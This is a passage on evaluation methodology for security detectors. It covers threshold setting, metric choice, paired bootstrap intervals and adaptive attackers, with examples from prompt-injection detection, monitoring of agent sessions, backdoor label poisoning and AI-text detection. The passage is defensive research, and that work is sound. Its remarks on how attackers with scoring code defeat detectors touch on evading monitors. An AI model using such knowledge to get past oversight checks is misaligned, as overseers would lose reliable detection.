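*Passing the Test You Trained On* chooses each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless items that it uses in the test. This gives all the detectors nearly equal false-alarm rates, so they are easier to compare. As the paper acknowledges, it also favours the detectors, because a real user would have to set the threshold in advance. A table could report results at both thresholds, the preset one for users and the matched one for comparing methods.

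A user who runs a detector on mixed traffic also needs a single threshold for all of it. Goehausen and Sousa therefore apply one threshold to all 16 benchmarks instead of tuning one for each. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with an FPR of at most 1%. But they chose it using results on the held-out folds, which include attacks, so their figures are probably still a little optimistic.

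### Equal limits on time and effort

A time limit per item, like the one in Aletheia's Quest, prevents a detector from winning through brute force. Unequal effort during development is harder to control, because researchers usually know their own detector best and tune it most.

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tried to limit how much settings and chance affected their results. They studied detectors that look for intruders in a graph of how a computer's processes, files and network connections affect one another. They ran the older detectors with their published settings where these existed, and otherwise chose settings that fitted a shared limit on computing resources. Varying the main settings around those starting points did not change their overall conclusions. They also ran every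 learned detector with five random seeds.

Orthrus, one of the older detectors, normally clusters the test scores to decide which are abnormal. Guerra and colleagues turned this step off because it needs the full set of test scores, which isn't available when a new event arrives. Leaving it on would have given Orthrus privileged access to the test.

Equal budgets can still be unfair if detectors have to use them in the same way. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, compared methods for finding maliciously changed labels in a set of 50,000 training images. When one method, SPECTRE, deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images in the whole set, it found 23% of the changed labels. When it deleted the same number from the one class that held almost all the changed labels, it found 80%. SPECTRE's scores are meaningful only within a class, so ranking all classes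 in a single list wastes most of its budget. No defender would know which class to search, so in their main comparison Dey and Islam let SPECTRE delete an equal share of every class, as its designers intended.

### Rankings that change with the metric or budget

Dey and Islam also show how much a ranking of methods can depend on the metric. The attack they study changes 3% of the labels so that the trained model assigns any image with a hidden trigger to a class the attacker chose. In one version of the attack, the model classifies dogs with the trigger as cats. For this version, Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images each method rated most suspicious, then retrained the model on the rest. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends much more than AUROC on the images rated most suspicious.

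| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour margin | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Plain prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |

A different method does best in each of the three columns. The last two rows are too close to separate on attack success, since trimmed prototypes alone varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. The gap between the prototype methods and the others is far larger, but AUROC ranks the two groups in the wrong order. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, which is mostly obviously correct labels, while the deletions come only from the top 5%.

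Guerra and colleagues similarly found that the best intrusion detector depended on the metric. On the Theia dataset, their own model, Theseus, had the best AUROC and average precision (a metric closely related to AUPRC). Velox did best on a metric that rewards finding at least one sign of each attack. An allowlist, which flags any program whose name or path did not appear in training, had the best F1 at the preset thresholds, 0.273 against 0.251 for Theseus.

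That order depended on the threshold. Guerra and colleagues had set it at the highest score of any harmless validation item, which is very strict. When they lowered it to 60% of that value, Theseus's F1 rose to 0.623, and its FPR of 0.03% was still well below the allowlist's 0.24%. They found this by trying thresholds on the test data, so a user could not have known to choose 60%. The result still shows that Theseus ranks the intruders' processes well and that it missed most of them because of the original threshold rule.

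Researchers should choose the main metric and the false positive rate to suit the intended user before they see any results. If another reasonable choice reverses the order of the detectors, the table should include that result too.

### An interval for the difference

In the invented example, A caught 30 more essays than B when both had the source model, a lead of 6 points. A different set of 500 essays would have given a somewhat different lead. A paired bootstrap, like the one in the prompt-security *SoK*, estimates how much the lead would vary. Researchers draw 500 essays at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and subtract B's catches from A's. They do this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval for the lead.

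Suppose detectors A and B both caught 270 of the essays, only A caught 60, only B caught 30, and neither caught 140. Because a hard sample of essays lowers both scores, the interval for the difference between their detection rates is fairly narrow, from about 2 to 10 points. If each detector were tested on a separate sample, the interval would run from about 0 to 12 points.

The same totals can also come from detectors that catch very different essays. If both detectors caught only 130 of the same essays, while A alone caught another 200 and B alone caught another 170, the paired interval would run from about −1.5 to 13.5 points, so A's lead could be due to chance. Readers can't distinguish these cases by their TPRs, so researchers should publish each detector's decision on each item.

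The interval so far does not include uncertainty in the thresholds. To include it, researchers can also resample the calibration items and reset both thresholds each time.

A paired comparison requires scoring both detectors on the same items, and missing results can prevent this. *BrowseSafe++* generally leaves out responses in which a model failed, refused or gave an answer in the wrong format. If two detectors fail on different pages, their scores then come from different test sets. Researchers can keep the comparison paired by counting each failure as a fixed outcome, such as a miss, or by dropping the item for both detectors.

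### When items belong together

The simple bootstrap treats the 500 attacks as independent. Suppose they were 50 essays, each reworded in ten ways. If a detector always caught either all ten versions of an essay or none, there would be only 50 independent results. When the detectors mostly agree, the interval for A's lead, 2 to 10 points, would widen to about −6 to 18 points. Resampling whole essays, each with all its versions, accounts for this dependence.

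This matters most when attack families overlap. If the same essay appears in three families, researchers should draw it once and use it in all three, because drawing separately within each family would treat its three versions as unrelated.

The two AgentDojo sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* contain 432 and 720 injected outputs, exactly 144 per attack in each set, so the same tasks probably recur under every attack. The paper groups outputs by task when it estimates the share of tasks with a false alarm, but for other metrics it draws outputs individually within each label. If tasks do recur, the intervals for those other metrics are too narrow.

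King and colleagues grouped their sessions into 153 clusters, sorting attacks by the planted material and harmless sessions by host. Some harmless sessions were used to test several attack families, so they gave each cluster the same weight wherever it appeared. They used paired differences to measure the gain from adding the transcript and tool list to the system calls. For XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, AUROC rose by 0.101, with an interval from 0.043 to 0.157. For TabICL, a pretrained tabular model, it rose by 0.038, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.098, so TabICL may not have gained at all.

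These intervals treat the seven attack families as fixed, so they apply to new sessions from those families but are little guide to performance on an eighth. Researchers could also resample the families, but seven is too few for a reliable interval. Reporting the result for each held-out family is more informative.

### Detectors that can't run at every level

Some detectors have no black-box version. A probe needs activations, so its entry in the text-only column of the table would be empty. Before leaving it empty, researchers can try running the same conversation through an open surrogate model and training the probe on that model's activations. This is a different detector, since it depends on how the surrogate represents the conversation, and it should have its own name in the table. But users without access to the target model could run it.

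If the surrogate version fails or doesn't suit the method, the detector should be listed as a reference row. King and colleagues treat Falco this way. Falco is a widely used set of rules for spotting suspicious system calls, and it can't read transcripts. They show its AUROC of 0.572 as a dashed line on the chart and don't include it among the ten detectors they compare.

A reference result can also show why a method fails. One method that Dey and Islam tested compares each image's label with those of similar images. Its AUROC was 0.546 when it judged similarity with a network trained on the altered labels, and 0.995 with the same kind of network trained on the correct labels, which no defender would have. Dey and Islam call the second result an oracle control. It shows that the method failed because of the altered training labels, not the network's design. With a public image model that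 had never used the labels, the method reached 0.967, so most of the loss was avoidable without privileged access.

### Published numbers that nobody can rerun

Before comparing new detectors, researchers should rerun an older one in its original setting and check that they get the published result. Dey and Islam came close for SPECTRE, with 90.9% accuracy and 1.0% attack success, compared with the published 91.5% and 1.7%. But a second version of the attack worked only 32% of the time in their rerun, compared with the published 99.9%. Their trigger marked one corner of the image, while the original marked four, and they based none of their claims on that version.

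Sometimes a rerun is impossible because the code is private or the company has withdrawn the model. In that case, Goehausen and Sousa adjust their own detector's threshold until its FPR equals the competitor's published FPR. This is better than comparing TPRs at different FPRs. But a competitor with a 1% FPR on its own harmless prompts could have a 5% FPR on someone else's, and a paired interval can't be computed without its decisions on each item. A published number belongs in a reference row with its source, unless the items, the access and the threshold rule all match.

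### Attackers who adapt

Evaluators also have to state what the attackers know about the detectors. They should test every detector in a ranking against attackers with the same knowledge and resources.

Dey and Islam gave an attacker the defender's scoring code. The method that had done best against an unaware attacker then did far worse than a cruder one, at least when the attacker targeted it. Attacks designed against one detector are usually a poor test of another, because the second detector never faces an attacker trying to beat it. A fair test with informed attackers needs separate attacks on each detector, designed with equal effort.

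### A model table

The table below adds two detectors to the invented example. C is a probe with no text-only version, and D is a commercial detector that the researchers could not rerun.

*Share of disguised AI-written essays caught at a target FPR of 1% (invented data). The test has 500 essays, one version of each, from three rewording methods held out of all training and tuning. A, B and C trained on the same texts from four other methods. They set their thresholds on the same 10,000 human essays, and the realised FPR comes from 10,000 others. Each had at most ten seconds per essay on the same hardware. The students did not know which detectors were in use. Leads are over the next detector with the same access, with 95% intervals from a paired bootstrap over essays. Rows without a rank are for reference.*

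| Access | Rank | Detector | Helper model | TPR | Realised FPR | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 | B (surrogate) | Open 7B model | 52% | 0.9% | 10 points (6 to 14) |
| Text only | 2 | A (surrogate) | Open 7B model | 42% | 1.1% | |
| Source model's probabilities | 1 | A (source model) | None | 66% | 1.2% | 6 points (2 to 10) |
| Source model's probabilities | 2 | B (source model) | None | 60% | 1.0% | |
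| Source model's activations | – | C (probe) | None | 70% | 1.1% | |
| Text only | – | D (published result) | Not disclosed | 58% | 0.8%, on other essays | |

C has the highest TPR but is unranked because no other detector in the test used activations. The company that owns the source model might still choose C, after checking on the same essays that its 4-point lead over A is larger than chance would explain. D's 58% is higher than B's 52%, but D's developers measured it on different essays, so a teacher choosing between B and D would need to test both on the same essays.
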